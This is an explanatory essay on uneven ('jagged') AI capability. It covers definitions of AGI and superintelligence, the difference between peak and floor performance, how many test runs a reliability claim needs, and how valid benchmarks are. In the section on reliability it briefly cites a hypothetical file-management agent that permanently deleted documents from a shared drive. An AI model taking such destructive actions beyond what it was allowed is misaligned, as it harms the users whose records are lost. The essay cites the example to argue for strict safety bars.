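# How to tell reliable general capability in AI systems from scattered superhuman results

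## Uneven AI performance and the words used to describe it

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems of late 2026 succeed at some tasks that had defeated every expert, and fail at others that most people find trivial. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and most can now take pictures as input too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Formal verification means that a computer has checked every step of the reasoning. The paper also reports that leading models from several companies gave the wrong answer when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the mugs in front (four) had no steam rising from them.

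We would trust a person who proved a great theorem to count mugs, but the same inference fails for AI models, so any single strong result from one is hard to interpret. It may reflect broad, reliable ability, or an isolated strength surrounded by weaknesses. Telling these apart requires a few terms that people often use loosely.

### The basic terms

Suppose a restaurant is hiring a cook. Every applicant makes the same ten dishes, and a judge marks them against a fixed sheet. The dishes and the sheet together are a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that allows comparisons between candidates. Capability is what a cook can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions, so a cook whose soufflé sometimes rises, given a good oven and no hurry, is capable of making soufflé. Reliability is how dependably the soufflé rises on the twentieth evening, in a different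 oven, or when the waiter words the order differently. Generality is the range of dishes the cook can make at a stated level, such as well enough to serve a paying guest.

The same set of attempts can measure a system's ceiling or its floor, depending on how many must succeed. If a cook makes a soufflé four times, requiring one good soufflé measures the ceiling, and requiring all four to be good measures the floor. Kelly and colleagues built their test of elementary tasks to measure the floor because they think standard benchmarks mostly measure the ceiling and hide performance below it.

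Jaggedness means that a system's strengths and weaknesses are uneven in a way that is unusual in people. People are uneven too, but a person's skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, argues that this is not true of AI. Mitchell cites researchers at Apple who added irrelevant details to school math word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

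Tests designed for people rely on related skills usually occurring together. A bar examination samples a few dozen points of law and relies on candidates who know those points also knowing much of the related law. Mitchell points out that it also relies on candidates not having memorized large parts of the internet. A model can therefore earn a lawyer's score without the abilities that the score indicates in a lawyer.

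### How the vocabulary arose

Researchers noticed this unevenness before today's language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to people because natural selection refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. This became known as Moravec's paradox. It described the AI of the 1980s well but is only a rough guide now, since machines routinely recognize speech and everyday objects.

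IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016. These narrow systems were superhuman at one game and useless for anything else. Few people were misled, because a chess computer accepts only chess positions, but a chatbot accepts any question and answers most in the same fluent prose, so users get no such warning about where its competence ends.

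A field experiment showed how uneven AI performance can affect people's work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One group had 18 realistic tasks about developing and selling a new product, which suited the model. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. A separate group had a business case that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. The figures in a spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but details in interview notes showed that it was wrong. On this case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without.

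The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", and stressed that tasks on either side of it can look equally difficult. The study has only one task outside the frontier, chosen for its outcome, so it shows that such tasks exist and can harm skilled users, but not how common they are. The model it tested is long out of date, although the journal *Organization Science* formally published the study only in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

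The shorter phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who posted it on 25 July 2024 as a word he had come up with. O'Toole (2026) recounts in *Phrase* that Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant study, replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it. Karpathy's examples were models that judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. In the longer text of *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy (2024) added models that made nonsensical moves at tic-tac-toe and counted two instead of three of the letter "r" in "barrier".

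Examples of this kind go out of date quickly. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday trick questions in text, once carried the claim that ordinary people outperform every tested model, but its makers have since struck that claim out. The claim was never very firm, because the human score of 83.7% came from nine people and the best model listed under it had reached 81.9%. New examples have replaced the old ones. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes Karpathy's amazement in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a hundred-thousand-line program yet advised him to walk to a car wash, where he would need the car. A list of known failures is therefore a poor guide to a current model, but the general pattern of uneven performance has lasted through several generations of models.

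### Why performance is uneven

Researchers offer several causes, some supported by much stronger evidence than others. The cleanest demonstration concerns training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

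Bhatia first invented a language for the puzzle with 17 symbols, or tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. A "sentence" begins with 16 tokens that describe the starting board, then lists the number of the tile that moves at each step, and ends with a full stop when the board is in order. A conventional algorithm solved a million random boards to produce a million sentences. A model of the same general type as the one behind ChatGPT then learned to predict the next token in them. Before training, it played at random, and most of its moves were physically impossible. After training, it solved 99.9% of random boards. Of 3,000 test boards, it solved 2,996 with exactly the algorithm's moves and two with different ones, and failed on two.

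Memorization cannot explain that score. The puzzle has 16!/2 possible boards, more than ten trillion, and the training set covered about 0.00001% of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move away from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. When given a board already in order, it should have responded with an immediate full stop, but it again made moves and lost. Its probabilities were no warning either, since it assigned more than 97% to its first wrong moves.

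The way Bhatia drew the boards explains this. Random boards are well scrambled, and most need at least 30 moves. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. The training solutions did include nearly finished positions a million times, because every solution passes through them, but these positions came after a long run of moves and almost never as the opening position. Whatever the model learned about them was tied to that setting. A person who learned the puzzle would normally master the easy boards first.

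The test deserves as much attention as the model. A set of 3,000 random boards had about a one in a thousand chance of including at least one easy board, so a benchmark drawn from the same source as the training data would almost never have exposed the weakness, however carefully its makers scored it.

It is less clear how much of this applies to large commercial models. Bhatia's experiment shows that uneven data is enough to produce superb play on hard cases and confident failure on easy ones, but large models train on far more varied material, so the experiment does not establish that uneven data caused the miscounted mugs. Two observations about OpenAI's models are suggestive. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Karpathy attributes the jump in chess ability from GPT-3.5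 to GPT-4 to what OpenAI put into the training data, but this is an insider's anecdote, and outsiders cannot separate the effect of the data from that of other differences between the two models.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, worked out what gaps in coverage would imply in theory. Picture all tasks along a line, with the model certain of the answer at scattered points and interpolating between them. If the true answers wander at random between two known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error at a task *x* is

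(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap of length *L* is *L*/6, so longer gaps have larger average errors. More users' tasks also fall in long gaps. Gans gives the example of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. When the known points fall at random at a constant density, a random task lands in a gap that is on average twice as long as the average gap.

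Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the experienced average to 3.4. The walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. In Gans's account, this is why larger models get better overall but remain just as uneven in relative terms. This conclusion assumes that new knowledge falls across the tasks in the same haphazard pattern as the old. Laboratories can aim new data at known gaps, and to the extent that they do, the pattern of unevenness will change along with overall performance. Gans's model is a theoretical argument about the effects of gaps and is not based on measurements of real systems.

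A second proposed cause is the way laboratories reward models in training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can compare a number or run a test. No comparable check exists for tactful advice or for noticing that someone who wants to use a car wash needs to bring the car. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, credits this kind of training with most of the year's progress and expects ability to "spike" near domains where answers can be checked.

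It is well established that such training raises scores in the domains it rewards. The idea that it also explains the overall shape of a model's abilities is plausible, but still conjecture. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reviewed comparisons with human experts and found that AI overtook them on bounded, well-specified tasks with answers that graders could evaluate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists with doctorates scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, models had passed the specialists. This pattern fits Karpathy's account, but some of it would appear even if his account were wrong, because researchers can only document AI overtaking people on tasks they can score. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the checkable rewards and one without, and compare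 them on related tasks that have no such check.

A more specific explanation for the letter-counting errors is that a language model does not receive text as letters. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. A model that receives "barrier" as one or two numbers must have learned indirectly which letters those numbers stand for. This makes spelling mistakes unsurprising, but it is an inference that the splitting caused any particular wrong count. One could check by giving the model the same word with its letters separated. The splitting also does not explain the mug example.

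In the test by Kelly and colleagues, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. The 73% depends on the mix of questions, which the researchers chose partly because some model had failed them, so it is not an estimate of errors in everyday use. The small benefit from extra reasoning is more informative. One possible explanation is that the model loses details when it converts the picture into numbers and can't recover them by reasoning longer. The results show that visual perception is weak, but they don't establish that this is the reason.

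Mitchell suggests that the odd errors may have a deeper cause in how language models learn. They learn mostly by passively predicting text, while people explore the world with bodies, curiosity and a stake in what happens. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, also regards the problem as fundamental and has said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Yet he argued in 2023 that predicting text well requires an understanding of the world, and that models had acquired one. The two views are compatible if that understanding is real but patchy. So far Mitchell's case rests on the contrast between how people and machines learn, and no experiment has yet shown that giving a model a body or a motive reduces the unevenness.

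### Peak, average and floor

Because performance is uneven, one number cannot describe a system. Suppose two cooks in the restaurant, Ana and Ben, both succeed with 90% of the dishes they make. Ana spoils each of the ten dishes one time in ten, at random. Ben makes nine dishes perfectly every time and always ruins the tenth. Each cook now makes every dish four times.

| | Average: share of all attempts that succeed | Ceiling: share of dishes with at least one success in four | Floor: share of dishes with four successes in four |
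|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 99.99% | about 66% |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Ana's expected ceiling is 1 − 0.1⁴ and her expected floor is 0.9⁴. The two cooks have the same average, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would rank them as equals. Ana is the better choice for someone who needs one outstanding meal and can throw the failures away. A restaurant that must serve every guest should hire Ben, provided it knows which one dish to take off the menu.

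A system can be useful for mathematical proof even if most of its attempts fail. If a proof-checking program such as Lean can pick out the one that works, a thousand failures use up only computing time. A proved theorem is therefore evidence of the system's peak, or best performance. When a warehouse uses a system to count objects in pictures and nobody checks the count, the result depends on the system's floor, or worst performance. Peak, average and floor need to be measured separately.

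## Stating the claim and how reliable the system must be

Terms for very strong AI rarely make clear whether they describe a system's best, average or worst performance. "Superhuman" can mean that a system has done something no person could do, that it scores higher than people on average, or that it hardly ever does worse than a person. "Superintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks) are ambiguous in the same way. Anyone testing such a claim has to choose a meaning first, because good evidence for one meaning can be nearly worthless for another.

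Claims about peak performance are the easiest to prove, because one success is enough. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November 2026, when AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The article says that human researchers still set the agenda, but concludes that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". That conclusion is fair for peak performance in mathematics, but the proofs don't show how well the systems perform in any other field.

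An average claim needs a sample of tasks from the whole field and a group of people who attempt the same tasks. It can be true even if the system fails every task of one kind. A floor claim needs a deliberate search for failures and many repeated trials, because one success barely supports it and one failure counts heavily against it.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory paper from 2022, joins a peak condition to a floor condition. Let Γ be a set of games and H a human player. The paper's definition of a superhuman AGI has three parts:

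- there is at least one game *G* in Γ in which the AGI outperforms H;
- there is no game *G*′ in Γ in which H outperforms the AGI;
- in no game do human experts judge the AGI's strategy to be below average.

A tester can establish the peak condition with a single game. The other two conditions cover every game in Γ, so if Γ is large or open-ended, a tester can only sample games from it and report how confident the sample makes them. Suppose one of the games is counting the mugs in a picture. A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis but miscounts the mugs when H counts them correctly is not superhuman by this definition.

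### The main definitions and their thresholds

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), gives the most detailed scheme. It rates systems on performance and generality. The performance levels are Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Skilled adults are people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with literate, fluent adults. On generality, a system is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as Superhuman Narrow AI. The chatbots of 2023 counted as Emerging AGI, and a general system at the Superhuman level would be artificial superintelligence (ASI).

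A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most of them and may be superhuman at a few, but it can fall below the median on the rest. The researchers chose not to specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be a very high percentage but probably not 100%, since people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. If the threshold were 95% on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, a system could fail 50 and still qualify, and those 50 might include every task that requires looking closely at a picture.

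The levels also don't specify how often a system must succeed at each task. The scheme rates potential rather than performance in use. The image generator DALL-E 2 got an Expert rating because it drew better than most people, although it sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers and ordinary users struggled to get its best work. Morris and colleagues also argue that a model that can write code or do mathematics but "is not reliably correct" falls short on performance. Without a stated success rate, one tester could rate a system by its best run in ten and another by its worst, and both could claim to follow the scheme.

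Another criticism, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is that classifying systems as either narrow or general makes generality all or nothing. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five grades instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. These grades suit current models better, since most are plainly not narrow but have obvious gaps.

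Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far a system must surpass humans and in whether it is compared with individuals or organizations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, required an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Levels of AGI accepts any margin over the best person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind report, sets a harder standard by requiring ASI to be more capable than large organizations of people. A system could outperform each individual engineer at every part of designing an aircraft and still be less capable than an aircraft company. All three definitions require breadth, so a system could not meet any of them by proving theorems alone, however many it proved.

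Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". One advantage of an economic definition is that wages and hours are measurable. Morris and colleagues point out that it misses abilities with no clear price, and that a capable system may create no economic value for legal or social reasons. Read literally, "most" also allows a system to fail at nearly half of all valuable work. But "highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to check everything it does, so the charter requires some reliability without giving a number.

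DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who co-wrote Levels of AGI, has since put much more weight on how well a system does at its weakest tasks. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he described a scale that starts with "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" would add exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and ASI would come after that. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the system must pass a suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must fail to find a weak point after months of searching. He had earlier told the Dwarkesh Podcast that failing to find one "with some effort" would be enough.

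Minimal AGI requires only what most people can do, so a system must be able to count mugs but need not prove new theorems. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, thinks this bar is too low. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he complains that Legg's phrase "typical human performance" dramatically lowers the standard the two men had discussed in public a year earlier. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports his "Einstein test", which is whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could derive general relativity. This tests peak ability, and almost no human would pass it.

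| Definition | Threshold | What a qualifying system may still fail at |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | A minority of tasks, of unstated size |
| ASI (Morris and colleagues) | Better than every person on most cognitive tasks | The same unstated minority |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Far better than people in virtually all domains | A few domains |
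| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Nearly half of valuable work, and anything without a price |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Tasks that most people typically do | Anything that most people can't do |

Other definitions use different comparison groups. *A Definition of AGI*, for instance, compares the system with a well-educated adult. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) splits AGI into weak, partial and full versions, which range from average human level to autonomous expert performance on roughly all intellectual tasks.

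### Whether AGI has already arrived

Because these thresholds are so far apart, well-informed people can look at the same models and disagree about whether AGI exists. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) makes the boldest case that it does, arguing that the evidence is clear. The four researchers work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego.

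According to Erika Johnson's account for their university, they start by saying that general intelligence need not be perfect, since no person is, and need not cover every task or resemble or exceed the human mind. They then sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding tiers. The Turing-test tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. Another San Diego group had found that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans. The expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They thought leading models had already met the first two tiers and that few people ever meet the third. The proofs of November 2026 came later and arguably belong in the third tier.

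Ethan Mollick took a more hedged position in April 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI", meaning superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that a human expert often has to find out where they can be trusted. The phrase describes the situation well, but it is hard to test as a definition because Mollick doesn't specify how many superhuman areas or how much unreliability would qualify.

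People who insist on a high minimum standard say no. Marcus's definition, which Morris and colleagues discuss, requires an AGI to be flexible, general and at least as resourceful and reliable as people. Legg considers even minimal AGI still to come. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one broad cognitive faculty will be unable to do some tasks that most people can.

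Other sceptics object to the type of evidence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because current benchmarks don't assess all of them. Morris and colleagues would reply that what matters is what a system can do, not how it does it. If a missing requirement makes a practical difference, some task should expose it, and testers can add that task. Performance tests can't settle whether a system meets a requirement that makes no practical difference.

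The best argument for the San Diego position is that people are uneven and fallible too. As Chen told Johnson, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." The argument also applies to hallucination, in which a model presents invented statements as fact, because people have false memories and biases.

This argument works against demands for perfection. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) notes that if AGI means the ability to learn anything learnable, people don't have it. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that people are the standard examples of general intelligence, so a sensible definition has to include at least the average person. If ten skills were unrelated, the chance that someone is above the median in all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Real skills tend to go together, so the true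 share is larger, but it is still a small minority. If the comparison for each skill is with people who practise it, as in *Levels of AGI*, probably nobody qualifies. Being "human-level" in that sense would take an organization with lawyers, chemists, translators of Finnish and other specialists.

The argument that people and models both make mistakes does much less to show that a model's failures are acceptable, because their error rates can differ greatly. A clerk might miscount once in 500 pictures, and a model once in ten. The pattern of mistakes also matters. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures jaggedness as departure from the usual human profile, and an employer's experience of people doesn't help predict where a model departs from it.

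Whether errors coincide also matters. Companies ask for a second signature on an invoice because two clerks will often make different mistakes. A second copy of the same model is a weaker check because it has the same blind spots as the first. How much weaker depends on the model and the task, and someone would have to measure it.

The San Diego researchers have a good case that current models belong in the same broad category as people, if that category can include imperfect and uneven minds. But their tiers mostly record what models can do at their best, and their case doesn't show that anyone can give a model a job and leave it unsupervised. Johnson reports that they regard perfect reliability as a commercial demand rather than part of intelligence. They may be right about what "intelligence" means, but someone deciding whether to use a system still needs a numerical measure of its reliability.

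### How autonomy and the cost of errors set the bar

How reliable a system must be depends on its use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the requirement rise with the system's autonomy. A bad suggestion from a coding assistant wastes some time if a programmer reviews the code before running it, but when an AI customer-service agent issues refunds unsupervised, its mistakes take effect before anyone checks them. The paper gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

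A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Let *b* be the benefit of a correct result, *c* the cost of an error and *p* the success rate. Running the system unattended pays on average only if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If each correct refund decision saves $5 of staff time and each wrong one costs $95, the system must be right more than 95% of the time to save money. If a wrong decision costs $4,995, the required accuracy rises to 99.9%. Suppose instead that an error still costs $95, but a reviewer who costs $1 a case catches nine errors in ten before they do harm. The average cost of an error falls to $9.50, and the required accuracy falls to (9.5 + 1) / (5 + 9.5), or about 72%.

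The reviewer's catch rate is the least certain part of this calculation. The consultants who used GPT-4 on a misleading business case did worse than colleagues who worked without it, so even skilled people can miss persuasive mistakes. A company that assumes a 90% catch rate should test its reviewers too.

Averages are also a poor guide when a single failure could be ruinous. Rabanser and colleagues compare two hypothetical file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. The researchers therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because good behaviour 99% of the time could hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

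Safety engineers set separate and far stricter limits for dangerous failures than for ordinary errors. Rabanser and colleagues cite Safety Integrity Level 4 (SIL 4), the top grade in the industrial standard IEC 61508, as a dangerous-failure probability below 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. That is the strict end of the range in the standard, which for equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown valve, runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. In aviation, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An office agent might need to file correctly 99% of the time and come close to SIL 4 for not wiping the company's records, and a claim about the agent should state both requirements.

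These engineering targets depend on definitions that nobody has settled for AI agents. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Measuring it requires agreement on what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and how often, and what conditions it will run under. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are unsettled for agents, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. An agent can also reach the right result unsafely. Until the field agrees on these definitions, each tester has to state them in the claim.

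### How many runs a reliability claim needs

Once the bar is fixed, the number of test runs follows from basic probability. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*. A system that is only 99% reliable gets through 299 runs without a failure with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A worse system has an even smaller chance. So 299 clean runs support the claim "at least 99% reliable" at 95% confidence. In general,

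*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*.

The 95% means that the test would wrongly pass a system at or below the required reliability at most one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this system is 99% reliable. At this confidence level, *n* runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*.

If one failure occurs, the tester has to account for a mediocre system passing with either no failures or exactly one. The condition becomes *pⁿ* + *n*(1 − *p*)*pⁿ*⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, and showing 99% reliability takes 473 runs instead of 299.

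| Reliability to support at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

Ten flawless demonstrations, which can look very impressive, support only about 74%.

The tester should choose the number of permitted failures before starting. Suppose a team plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473 runs without another. One failure in 473 runs would be a pass if the team had planned that test from the start. Extending the test after a failure gives the system a second chance, so a system that is exactly 99% reliable would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

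It is usually worth designing the test to allow a failure. A system that is 99.9% reliable, with one-tenth the failure rate the bar allows, has only a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If the test instead uses 473 runs and permits one failure, the same system has a 92% chance of passing.

Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest reliability requirements. To support a claim of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours, an aircraft would have to fly for about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without such a failure. Aviation engineers instead rely on redundancy and on detailed analysis of how each part can fail. Nobody can yet provide that kind of analysis for a language model, whose failure modes researchers have barely begun to classify. A builder who needs SIL 4 has to put well-understood safeguards around the model, such as backups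 it can't delete, so that a model error doesn't cause a disaster.

All these figures assume independent runs, but runs in AI tests often aren't independent. Suppose a tester runs 30 tasks ten times each and every run succeeds. If the system behaves like Ben, who always succeeds or always fails at a given dish, the nine repeats of each task add no information. The tester then has only 30 independent observations, which support about 90% reliability rather than the 99% that 300 would support. Most systems fall somewhere between Ana and Ben, but without evidence of where, it is safer to count tasks instead of runs. One of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used has 26 usable tasks. In the worst case, a perfect record on it would support only about 89% reliability on new tasks of the same kind, no matter how many times the tester repeated each task. Runs can also share a cause of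 failure, such as an overloaded server or a faulty tool, so it helps to spread them over several weeks.

An unrepresentative sample is worse, because more runs do not fix it. By the same arithmetic, the score of Bhatia's puzzle-solving model supports about 99.8% reliability on random boards, but it is not evidence of reliability on the nearly solved boards that the model failed to solve. Suppose that 5% of the requests a company receives are of a kind that its test leaves out, and that the system gets half of those wrong. Its reliability in use is then at most 97.5%, even if it passes the test a million times without an error.

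A pass also applies only to the version and environment tested. Developers update models, and companies change their databases and tools, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

### A claim that someone could test

The claim "This system is superhuman at office work" is too vague to check. Here is a version, for an imaginary company and model, that a tester could support or fail to support.

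| Part of the claim | Filled in |
|---|---|
| System and tools | Model M, version of 1 December 2026, with a web browser, a spreadsheet and read-only access to the order database. No human help. |
| Domains | Checking invoices against orders; deciding refund requests; summarizing supplier contracts; scheduling deliveries; counting stock in photographs. |
| Comparison group | Clerks with at least two years' experience in the domain, who work on the same cases with the same tools and a limit of 30 minutes per case. |
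| Success rate | At least 99% of cases correct in every domain, at 95% confidence, and no more errors in any domain than the clerks make. |
| Conditions | For each domain, a random sample of 473 different cases from the past year's records, in the customers' original wording, with one attempt per case over four weeks. Two auditors, who don't know whether a person or the model did the work, mark every result. At most one failure per domain. Any disclosure of a customer's personal data fails the whole test. |

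The test takes 2,365 runs. The tester can keep the 95% confidence level in each domain without correcting for testing five of them, because the claim covers every domain and a system that falls short in even one has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the model failed twice on the stock photographs, the test would not support the claim, even if the contract summaries were flawless. Those two failures wouldn't prove that the model is below 99% on photographs.

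The model could meet the 99% success rate and still be a worse choice than the clerks if they get 99.9% of refund requests right. If they get only 97% right, it could beat them and still fall short of 99%.

The test also often rejects good systems. A model that is truly 99.9% reliable in all five domains has only about a 65% chance of passing. A company worried about rejecting such a model should plan more cases and permit more failures. For a 99% bar, permitting two failures per domain requires 628 cases instead of 473.

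## Choosing the tasks and the people to compare with

The claim about office work specified five domains and a comparison group, but someone still has to pick the invoices and photographs, decide what counts as a correct answer, and recruit the clerks. Each choice can make a system look stronger or weaker than it is, and nobody can tell which from the final percentage alone.

### From an ability to a set of questions

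A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A driving test that asked only about road signs would have little, because a person can know every sign and be unable to park. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into the ability of interest, the task that stands in for it and the scoring rule. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the official number. A model can reason correctly but lose the point through an arithmetic error, or get the point by remembering the answer. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but are warier of treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

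The team started from 46,114 papers at six leading AI conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how the designers built each benchmark.

| Choice | What the reviewers found among 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defining the ability | 78.2% gave a definition, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Choosing tasks | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks |
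| Sampling | 12.3% took all their questions from data that was easy to get; 17.1% used some random sampling |
| Grading | 81.3% used exact matching at least in part; 17.1% used a language model as a judge at least in part |
| Comparing | 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests; 32.4% included a human baseline |
| Justifying | 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it should |

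These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers judged the same 46 papers, their agreement was only 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. Still, moderate disagreement between reviewers can't account for the finding that about five in six papers compared models without any error estimate.

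Bad sampling is easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how well it solves the same kind of problem with awkward numbers. The office test avoids this because the company has a complete list of last year's cases and can draw from it at random. Nobody has a list of all reasoning problems, let alone all cognitive tasks, so anyone testing a claim about general intelligence has to decide what belongs on it, and two sensible people can decide differently.

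Benchmark names are less informative than they look. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities and the tests measured them properly, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

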